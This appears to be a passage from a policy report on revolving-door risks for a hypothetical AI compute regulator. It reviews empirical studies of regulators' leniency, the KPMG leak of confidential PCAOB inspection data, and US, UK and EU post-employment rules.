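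### Credit analysts

Like regulators, credit-rating analysts judge companies that may hire them, though they are private employees. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who moved to companies they had rated. They compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings and looked at how the gap changed before the analysts switched jobs. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, but the study found no sign that they did so for other companies they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at about 10 percent of a standard deviation in ratings, which is modest. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the companies' credit.

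*The job rating game* (Kempf, 2020) studied analysts who rated securities backed by pools of loans. It found that the investment banks that sold these securities were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and that analysts became more accurate when their chances of being hired rose. But according to the economics website ProMarket, Kempf also found that analysts in their last year at the rating agency Moody's started to do worse when rating securities from the bank they were about to join.

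Together, the two studies suggest that the hope of a bank job can make an analyst more accurate for years and then less accurate about one bank. An agency that looked only at an employee's average performance could easily miss the change.

### Securities lawyers

deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases that the SEC brought over false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

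SEC lawyers who left for law firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise their results were no different from those of other SEC lawyers. The difference was clearer for those who joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that a lawyer's future firm had defended, damages were 28 percent higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8 percent more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4 percent more likely. These firms apparently wanted lawyers who had proved they could win.

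The results were less reassuring where contacts may have mattered more. Among lawyers who joined specialist firms, some measures of enforcement were weaker for those based in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, and for those whose new firms already employed many former SEC lawyers. Che's model predicts this if such firms pay more for connections, although most of the study's other tests favored the human capital explanation.

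The study included only cases in which the SEC had filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to do a company a favor might have ended the investigation earlier, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigates but does not charge. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a similar criticism of an unnamed academic study in *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013), saying that it had examined "only a sliver of the SEC's work". deHaan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They tried to address it by looking at heavily publicized cases, which the SEC would have found hard to drop, and saw no difference in the results.

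### Bank supervisors and the firms that hire them

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) examined regulators' departures rather than their decisions. It used about 34,000 online résumés to trace the careers of people who had worked for American bank regulators from 1988 to 2013. If officials earned industry jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left for industry when their agencies were being strict.

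Roughly 3 percent of staff in the sample left in a typical year. When an agency's enforcement in a state was one standard deviation above average, the share leaving for private jobs was about 0.3 percentage points higher, and the number of people joining the agency rose much more. The study also cites earlier evidence that state bank examiners who gave harsher ratings were more likely to move to the private sector.

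Lucca and colleagues see this as more consistent with "regulatory schooling", in which people join a regulator to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to industry. This would give officials a different bad incentive, to favor rules so complicated that companies need former officials to explain them. However, the researchers did not measure how complicated the rules were, and they call their test "naïve". Much enforcement happens when banks are in trouble, which is also when they need help with their regulators. An official could still be lenient towards one bank while the agency as a whole became stricter.

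Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. On the day they announced the hire, the firms' share prices rose an average of 0.6 percent more than their industry's. Investors might have expected either favors from the regulator or better management.

The firms became safer after hiring former regulators. In the quarter after a hire, the firm-specific part of their share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average. They also borrowed less relative to their size. There was no such change when they hired executives without regulatory experience. Shive and Forster found little sign of reduced enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. They had data only on public enforcement, which would not include an inquiry that a regulator quietly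 closed, so they conclude that any exchange of favors was not "flagrant".

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The research on patents and credit ratings found that people treated a future employer more leniently than everyone else. The main results on SEC lawyers and bank supervisors are about how strict they were overall. An official can be strict in general and still be lenient towards one company.

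Individual discretion also matters. A patent examiner can effectively decide an application alone. The SEC cases had an average of 2.35 lawyers each and went through a federal court, so a lawyer who wanted to be lenient would have had to persuade colleagues or deceive them.

Employers can also see some qualities more easily than others. A law firm can look up how much an SEC lawyer won in damages, so a tough record is a good way for the lawyer to show skill. With patents, a law firm can see an examiner's favor more easily than the examiner's skill. The examiner's name appears prominently on letters to the firm, so the firm knows at once who approved its application, but it may take years for anyone to discover that the patent was poor.

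Eckstein, Granov and Shillo argue in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that restrictions on officials moving into industry should depend on the agency, the official's seniority and the new job. Of the 6,430 directors and executives they examined at the largest American listed companies, 495 had worked in government, but only 128 of those had moved within the same sector. The data don't show how these people behaved in office, and they leave out the middle-ranking engineers who would do most of a compute regulator's technical work.

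### What officials bring from industry

An official hired from a chip company may know where its engineers would hide a problem but also trust them too readily. Two older studies found that members of the Federal Communications Commission who had worked in industry were more sympathetic to it. Dal Bó objected in his 2006 review that the effect of working in industry was hard to separate from that of party politics. In deHaan and colleagues' smaller sample of lawyers with known earlier careers, those from private law firms were no softer or tougher than the rest.

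A newer study by Kubic, Silva and Toynbee, which they summarized in *Conflicted Regulators* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024), found that old ties did weaken oversight. SEC staff who had worked for accounting firms and now reviewed companies' financial reports provided weaker oversight when a company was a client of their former firm, even though they were not reviewing the firm's work directly. The effect could last several years, but the SEC restricted such assignments only during a reviewer's first year. The effect was smaller for reviewers who had worked elsewhere between the accounting firm and the SEC.

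The problem also fades as reviewers gain experience as regulators, according to Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight*, which dates the study to 2026. Toynbee still sees an advantage in hiring from industry. In *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, she told Blumberg that these hires have practical knowledge and can focus on high-risk areas. The SEC therefore has to weigh having more reviewers against the risk of poorer reviews.

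Recusal rules pose a serious difficulty for a compute regulator because so few companies design AI chips. A former Nvidia engineer who had to avoid Nvidia's products and its customers' data centers would have little left to inspect.

### How KPMG got the inspection list

KPMG is one of the four largest accounting firms. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, inspects a sample of KPMG's audits each year. Inspectors read the files to see whether the auditors did enough work to support their conclusions. They found deficiencies in nearly half of the KPMG audits they inspected in 2013, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*.

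KPMG then recruited Brian Sweet, a supervisor at the PCAOB. The SEC alleged that while preparing to leave, he downloaded confidential inspection material that he thought might help him in his new job. More leaks followed, and Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019) summarizes the SEC's finding that the leaked information came from PCAOB staff who wanted jobs at KPMG.

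The magazine *Chief Investment Officer* reports that senior members of the group responsible for KPMG's audit quality obtained confidential PCAOB information, including lists of planned inspections. A firm that knows which audits inspectors will examine can concentrate on those files and ignore the rest. KPMG staff changed the documentation of audits they had already finished, so inspectors would have seen better files than the original work justified. The PCAOB could no longer treat its sample as representative of the firm's other audits.

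In January 2018 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged six accountants. In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant to assess its ethics controls. It admitted the SEC's allegations, including that staff had shared answers in internal training exams, according to Reuters' *KPMG to pay $50M for using stolen data, exam fraud*. An SEC enforcement director called the use of the leaked information "literally stealing the exam". The PCAOB later fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved (PCAOB, 2022).

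None of the statistical studies would have detected this leak. The inspectors who examined the files could have been completely honest and strict, but their visit was much less useful because KPMG already had the information. Leaking it was also an ideal favor for someone seeking a job, because KPMG could immediately see its value without the PCAOB seeing that anyone had leaked it.

Despite the scandal, audit firms may still have good reason to hire former inspectors. Research described in George Mason University's *Do Former Regulators Improve Quality Audits* (2024) found potential benefits for audit quality when they do. A former inspector can teach a firm what a good audit looks like without revealing which audits the regulator will check.

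### The same leak at a data center

A leaked list of the servers to be checked could defeat the random chip count described earlier. In that example, a company had secretly sold 250 of its 12,500 declared servers, and inspectors checked 150. On average, only three of the 150 would be missing. If the company got the list the night before, it could expect to pass by retrieving or faking about three servers instead of 250, and inspectors might report that the registry was accurate.

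The regulator can prevent that leak by drawing the server numbers after inspectors arrive, but staff could still reveal the place and date of the visit, which would be enough for the company to hide chips it never declared. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so 250 servers weigh about 33 tonnes and would fit in a few trucks. A company with a week's notice could move them to another building until the inspectors left.

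A company could hide a forbidden use of its chips even faster. It could stop a training job and start a harmless one within minutes, then alter its own logs, much as KPMG altered its files. It could not rewrite a seller's delivery records or a utility's past meter readings, but those show how many chips arrived or how much electricity they used, and much less about what the chips were computing.

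### Where a compute regulator would be most exposed

These comparisons suggest that the risk would vary from task to task.

| Task | Closest case | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a tamper-resistant chip | Patent examiners | One or two specialists decide, and the applicant may hire them |
| Deciding whether a new product counts as an AI chip | Patent examiners | The judgment is technical and few outsiders can check it |
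| Assessing a company's account of its workloads | Credit analysts | The same person may assess a future employer repeatedly |
| Counting chips on site | The KPMG leak | A second team can repeat the count, but the schedule is valuable |
| Taking a company to court over hidden chips | SEC lawyers | Several people work on the case, and the result is public |

Chip approvals would probably be more vulnerable to this leniency than patent approvals. A patent examiner can choose among dozens of law firms, but a firmware specialist may have only five or six likely employers, all of which the regulator oversees. If regulators are lenient towards every company that might hire them, as patent examiners were, they could favor most of the industry. Companies are also competing hard for AI specialists, and patent examiners were most lenient when employers were hiring. A single mistaken approval could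 put a faulty security feature in hundreds of thousands of chips.

The prospect of an industry job is less worrying among staff who assess workloads if the regulator later learns whether they were right, because companies could then recognize and reward accuracy, as banks did with credit analysts. But if nobody checks what the chips computed, nobody can tell a good assessment from a careless one, and an official gains little by being thorough.

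Court cases resemble the work in which SEC lawyers were toughest. An official who proves that a cloud company hid 50,000 chips will impress law firms and the company's competitors. The risk of leniency is much greater when officials decide whether to start an investigation. An inspector who notices 4,000 missing chips and accepts the company's first explanation may leave no public record, and the studies of enforcement did not have data on such decisions.

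## Who moves between government and AI, chip and cloud companies, and what rules restrain them?

People move between governments and AI companies in both directions, and some work for both at once. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, entered government in 2024 and led AI safety work at what is now CAISI, the American center that tests advanced models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit foundation that oversees OpenAI. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he is still a senior technical adviser in the Commerce Department but will stay out of government work on OpenAI, including tests of its models.

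Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and that he hoped to help with oversight. Neither his move nor any other described here implies misconduct.

### Who has moved

The moves in the table come from Financial News, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) and the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). The last is a newsletter from a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government.

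| Person | Public post | Company post | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser, 2025 | OpenAI, leading a policy team, 2026 | Axios |
| Morgan Dwyer | Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office, under Biden | OpenAI, by August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |
| Benjamin Schwartz | The same office, leading its national security division | OpenAI, by August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |
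| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council, under Biden | Anthropic, by August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff, first Trump term | Anthropic, director, February 2026 | Financial News |
| Matt Clifford | Chair of ARIA, a British research agency, until September 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Financial News |
| Collin Burns | Chosen to lead CAISI, then replaced, April 2026 | Earlier a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | The Daily Signal |

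Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The British institute recruited two of its leaders from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from venture capital to advise on AI. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Sacks left earlier that year for a presidential advisory council on science, and Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June.

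Burns's case suggests that people can also lose government jobs because they worked at an AI company. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the administration removed Burns after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. His replacement, a former Energy Department official, left after three months. If the Post is right, Burns was removed because of his former employer, whereas a neutral conflict-of-interest rule would have been based on the shares he held and the decisions he would make.

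None of these reports names anyone who went directly from the export-control bureau (BIS) or the EU AI Office to Nvidia, AMD, Intel or a large cloud company. The two CHIPS officials come closest, since their office paid chipmakers to build factories in the United States, but they joined an AI laboratory.

### What a list of names leaves out

No public body appears to count moves between government and AI, chip and cloud companies. The closest to a systematic count is the Revolving Door Project's tracker, which lists more than 100 former senior Biden officials in the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. The tracker covers only moves from the Biden administration into industry, and it counts lobbyists, consultants and investors as part of that industry.

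The tracker cannot show how common such moves are without the number of officials who could have made them. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so if all 100 people came from those posts, they would make up about 2.5 percent. Researchers have done better outside AI. For example, *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2024) set out to trace the careers of senior American regulators as a group instead of collecting prominent cases.

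Many people also move between government and industry indirectly. Ball worked at a think tank between his jobs at the White House and OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, co-led a 2025 study that informed California's AI law, SB 53. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* reports that he then joined the trust that oversees Anthropic's public mission, and later the company. He influenced the rules without working for a regulator, so he could easily be missing from a list of former officials.

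Ben Buchanan, a White House AI adviser under Biden, was on loan from Georgetown University, which kept paying him and billed the government each month. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that his center at Georgetown got nearly all its money from a foundation whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. This link to Anthropic is weak, since taxpayers ultimately covered his salary, but it would not appear in a list of company employees.

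The largest gap in records of these moves is among mid-level engineers, whose job changes rarely make the news. An engineer who leaves a regulator for a cloud company might announce it only on a networking site. Even a complete list of moves would not show how anyone behaved in office.

### What American law forbids

Former officials in the United States may usually work for whomever they like, but the main law, 18 U.S.C. § 207, restricts what they can do for a new employer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012), former executive-branch employees may never represent a private party before the government on a specific case in which they were personally and substantially involved. For two years after they leave, the ban also covers cases that were under their official responsibility, even if they did no work on them.

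Senior staff face a further one-year ban on contacting their former agency to influence it on any matter. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) explains that whether the ban applies depends mostly on salary. It covers anyone whose basic pay is at least 86.5 percent of a rate on the scale for political appointees, or about $197,000 in 2026. Local supplements and bonuses do not count, so engineers on the ordinary federal scale are below the threshold. A former official under the ban can still advise colleagues behind the scenes and lobby Congress or other agencies.

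Section 208 applies while people are still in office. Officials commit a crime if they work on a matter that could affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child, or a company they are negotiating with for a job. They usually avoid this by recusing themselves, which means handing the matter to someone else. A superior can also grant a waiver after deciding that the interest is too small to affect the official's work. The White House gave Sacks waivers in 2025 so that he could advise on cryptocurrency and AI despite investments in those fields.

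Officials can also sell the asset. If they first get a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics, they can postpone the tax on their profit by putting the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. A recruit who sold $1 million of Nvidia shares that cost her $200,000 would owe $160,000 at a 20 percent federal tax rate, but with the certificate she would pay only when she sold the replacement investments.

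### One inspector, three sets of rules

Suppose an engineer has spent three years inspecting a cloud company's data centers for a national compute regulator. She earns $180,000 and supervises nobody. The company offers her $300,000 to run its compliance team.

Under American law she must stop work on matters affecting the company once she starts discussing the job, unless she has a waiver. If she accepts, she can start as soon as she leaves the regulator. She can never represent the company before the government in a dispute over an inspection she carried out, but she can help a colleague prepare to do so. She must still keep the regulator's confidential information secret. If the regulator had used a special pay authority to raise her basic salary to $260,000, she would also have to wait a year before contacting it on the company's behalf.

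In Britain, a civil servant at the inspector's level who had dealt with the company would need her department's permission to take a job within a year of leaving. The department could approve the job, delay it, or attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying. In October 2025, the government abolished the committee that advised on the most prominent cases. The Civil Service Commission now handles the most senior officials, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards handles former ministers, who may have to repay severance after a serious breach. The inspector's department would still decide her case, as it would have before the reform. The regulator would need its own rules if its staff were not civil servants.

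The EU's staff rules are potentially the strictest. For two years after leaving, former officials must tell their old institution about any new job. The institution may forbid the job or set conditions if it relates to the official's last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests. If the institution doesn't answer within 30 working days, it is deemed to have consented. Senior officials are also, in principle, banned for 12 months after leaving from lobbying their former colleagues about matters they handled. EU staff may not hold a financial interest in companies they oversee if it could impair their independence.

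| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must she get approval for the job? | No | Yes, for one year | She must give notice for two years |
| Can the authorities stop her from starting? | No | They can delay her | They can forbid it |
| Can she advise the company privately? | Yes, without using confidential information | Yes, unless a condition prevents it | Yes, unless a condition prevents it |

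The American rules are the most predictable for the engineer, but they let the company hire her for her knowledge of how inspectors work. The European rules could prevent that if officials are willing to refuse her permission to take the job. However, an agency that often refuses may find it harder to recruit, which gives its managers a reason to approve such moves.

### Shares that are hard to sell

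Recruits from Nvidia, Google or Amazon can sell their shares on a stock exchange within a day. Private AI companies usually restrict who can buy their shares, so recruits from those companies may have to wait for an organized sale, which might happen once a year or never, and the tax certificate doesn't help them until they can sell.

American ethics rules exempt small holdings of publicly traded shares, but not shares in private companies. An official with even a small private holding must therefore recuse herself or get a waiver. If an engineer at the agency kept $2 million in a company's shares and one of the agency's decisions raised the company's value by 10 percent, she would gain $200,000, more than most federal engineers earn in a year.

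Many recruits would also lose shares that had not yet vested, because companies usually transfer ownership in stages. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He was not joining a regulator, but a recruit would face the same choice between waiting for the shares and giving them up. If a company let recruits keep vesting while they worked for the government, they would have a growing stake in a business they might have to inspect.

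A compute law could require privately held AI companies to buy back the vested shares of employees who join the regulator. An independent valuer would have to set the price, because a company could overpay as a gift to a future inspector. A stock-market listing would solve most of the problem by letting employees sell their shares to other investors, although they often cannot sell for several months after the listing.

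### Do cooling-off periods work?

In *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, the economists Law and Long (2012) studied the commissions that set electricity prices in American states. Between 1960 and 1996, many states passed laws, in different years, restricting the jobs officials could take after leaving government. They compared price changes in states that adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet adopted one. If the hope of a utility job had made commissioners generous to utilities, prices should have fallen once the law made such jobs harder to get.

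Industrial customers' prices fell by roughly 5 to 9 percent relative to trend in the first four years, but then the effect disappeared. The laws had no clear effect on the prices that households and shops paid. Law and Long suggest that utilities may have found other ways to influence commissioners, or that rising costs eventually forced prices up. The comparison is fairly convincing because the laws covered state employees in general, so states probably did not adopt them because of electricity prices. But the early effect appeared for only one of three kinds of customer, which makes chance harder to rule out.

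Law and Long also traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those barred by law from working on their old cases had served about three years less and were about 40 percentage points less likely to go into the private sector. The rule may have shortened their service because each extra year added to the cases they would have to avoid later. The sample is small, and they advise caution. In an earlier article, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), Law and Long found that commissioners in states with such laws also had less expertise.

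Kalmenovitz and colleagues found stronger effects in the federal government. Using the pay records of 22 million employees, they found that unusually many people in 33 agencies earned just under the salary at which the one-year contact ban begins. They estimate that 49 percent of the regulators in those agencies gave up pay to avoid the ban, about $6,400 on average.

Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission were exempt from this ban until 2013. Their salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended, and SEC lawyers above the threshold became more active in enforcement once the ban applied to them. This change is better evidence of leniency than a comparison of people who left with people who stayed, although the lawyers above the threshold were more senior and may have differed in other ways.

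The clustering shows a flaw in the American rule, which ties the restriction to salary. A firmware engineer at a compute regulator might turn down a raise to $200,000 because she would rather earn $195,000 and avoid the ban. The regulator could prevent this by tying the restriction to her duties, as American banking law does for examiners who lead the supervision of a bank. They may not take a paid job at that bank for a year, whatever they earned.

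Some states have also moved from restricting lobbying to restricting employment. The Maine Legislature's *Post-term employment restrictions; commissioners* (2025) bars utility commissioners from seeking or accepting work from a utility in the state, including consulting and board seats, until 12 months after their service ends. Wisconsin Public Radio describes a bill for a three-year ban in Wisconsin. The bill's sponsor said she could not substantiate claims that commissioners approved price rises to protect their job prospects, but wanted to address the public's suspicion.

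### Paying people to wait, and other remedies

A regulator could keep paying departing inspectors during a waiting period, without giving them access to its offices or records. If six members of the hypothetical 50-person technical team left for regulated companies each year, paying each of them for six months at $260,000 a year would cost $780,000, less than 1 percent of a $100 million budget. Most of the team would lose relatively little by waiting, but a machine-learning expert who could earn $1.2 million a year in industry would be about $470,000 worse off. The new employer could make up the difference with a larger signing bonus.

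A waiting period therefore does more to protect information than to change incentives. Inspection plans go out of date within months, so a company would gain much less from hiring someone who last saw them six months earlier. KPMG, by contrast, recruited an inspector who had current knowledge of the audit regulator's plans. Six months would do little to weaken an inspector's friendships with former colleagues, and she would still know the methods that the regulator continued to use.

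Recusal is easy to require, but companies can abuse it. A company could try to get a troublesome inspector off its case by offering her a job, hoping that she would discuss the offer and have to recuse herself. American rules let her stay on the case if she turns the offer down at once. If a regulator has only one or two specialists in a subject, even a few weeks of good-faith job talks could leave it with nobody qualified to replace her.

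Rotation breaks up friendships between inspectors and a site's staff, but the next company an inspector visits may also want to hire her. A more direct safeguard would be to recheck her work. When an inspector leaves for a company she has inspected, the regulator could repeat a sample of the chip counts she did there in her final year. She would know in advance that if she overlooked a gap of 4,000 chips, it might be discovered just after she started her new job.

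Inspectors could report job offers confidentially to an ethics officer, and the regulator could publish only the moves that happen. Publishing every offer would be intrusive, and rival companies would learn whom to bid for. If the public list of moves included names, dates and the companies each person had inspected, researchers could also test for the kind of favoritism they found among patent examiners.

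Banning regulators' staff from owning shares is the easiest remedy to apply to listed companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission forbids many of its employees from owning shares in specified nuclear companies. A compute regulator could do the same for chip, cloud and AI companies while allowing diversified funds, most of which will own some Nvidia shares. The ban would not remove the conflict of interest of an engineer who owns no shares in these companies but expects a large share award from her next employer.

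### Would strict rules drive away the experts?

The most serious objection to these rules is that they could discourage the few qualified applicants, because a government job is worth less to them if it makes returning to industry harder. Law and Long's findings on expertise support this concern, as does research on politicians. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, by Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, found that after such laws took effect, fewer new candidates ran for state legislatures, incumbents became less likely to leave, and more elections had only one candidate.

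Findings about legislators may not apply to engineers, however, and the one estimate for the federal workforce is small. In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' economic model, extending the contact ban from one year to two would reduce the supply of federal workers by 0.13 percent and leniency by 0.5 percent. Abolishing the ban would raise recruitment by 0.2 percent and leniency by 1.7 percent. A summary by Drexel University's LeBow business school instead says abolition would raise leniency by almost 3 percent and labor supply by 0.07 percent. On either set of figures, the existing rule appears to have little effect on who applies.

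That is only partly reassuring, because the model covers the government as a whole and a ban only on contacting one agency. An engineer who never wanted to lobby would lose almost nothing under such a ban. A ban on working for any chip or cloud company would cost her far more, since those companies may be the only ones that need her skills. A year-long ban without pay could cost a machine-learning expert $1.2 million.

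A narrower rule would bar inspectors only from companies they had recently inspected. The engineer in the invented case could not join the cloud company for a year, but she could accept an offer from a competitor the next day. This would remove much of her reason to favor the cloud company without closing off her career, and paid leave would further reduce the burden on her. The regulator would have to state the rule in the job advertisement, since people may reasonably accept a restriction they would resent if it were imposed later.

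A ban on joining recently inspected companies would work less well for specialists who had inspected every likely employer, because it would in effect bar them from the industry. The regulator could divide the companies among its specialists, so that each could still join a company they had not inspected. But with only ten machine-learning experts and a handful of very large companies, only two or three experts would know any one company well.
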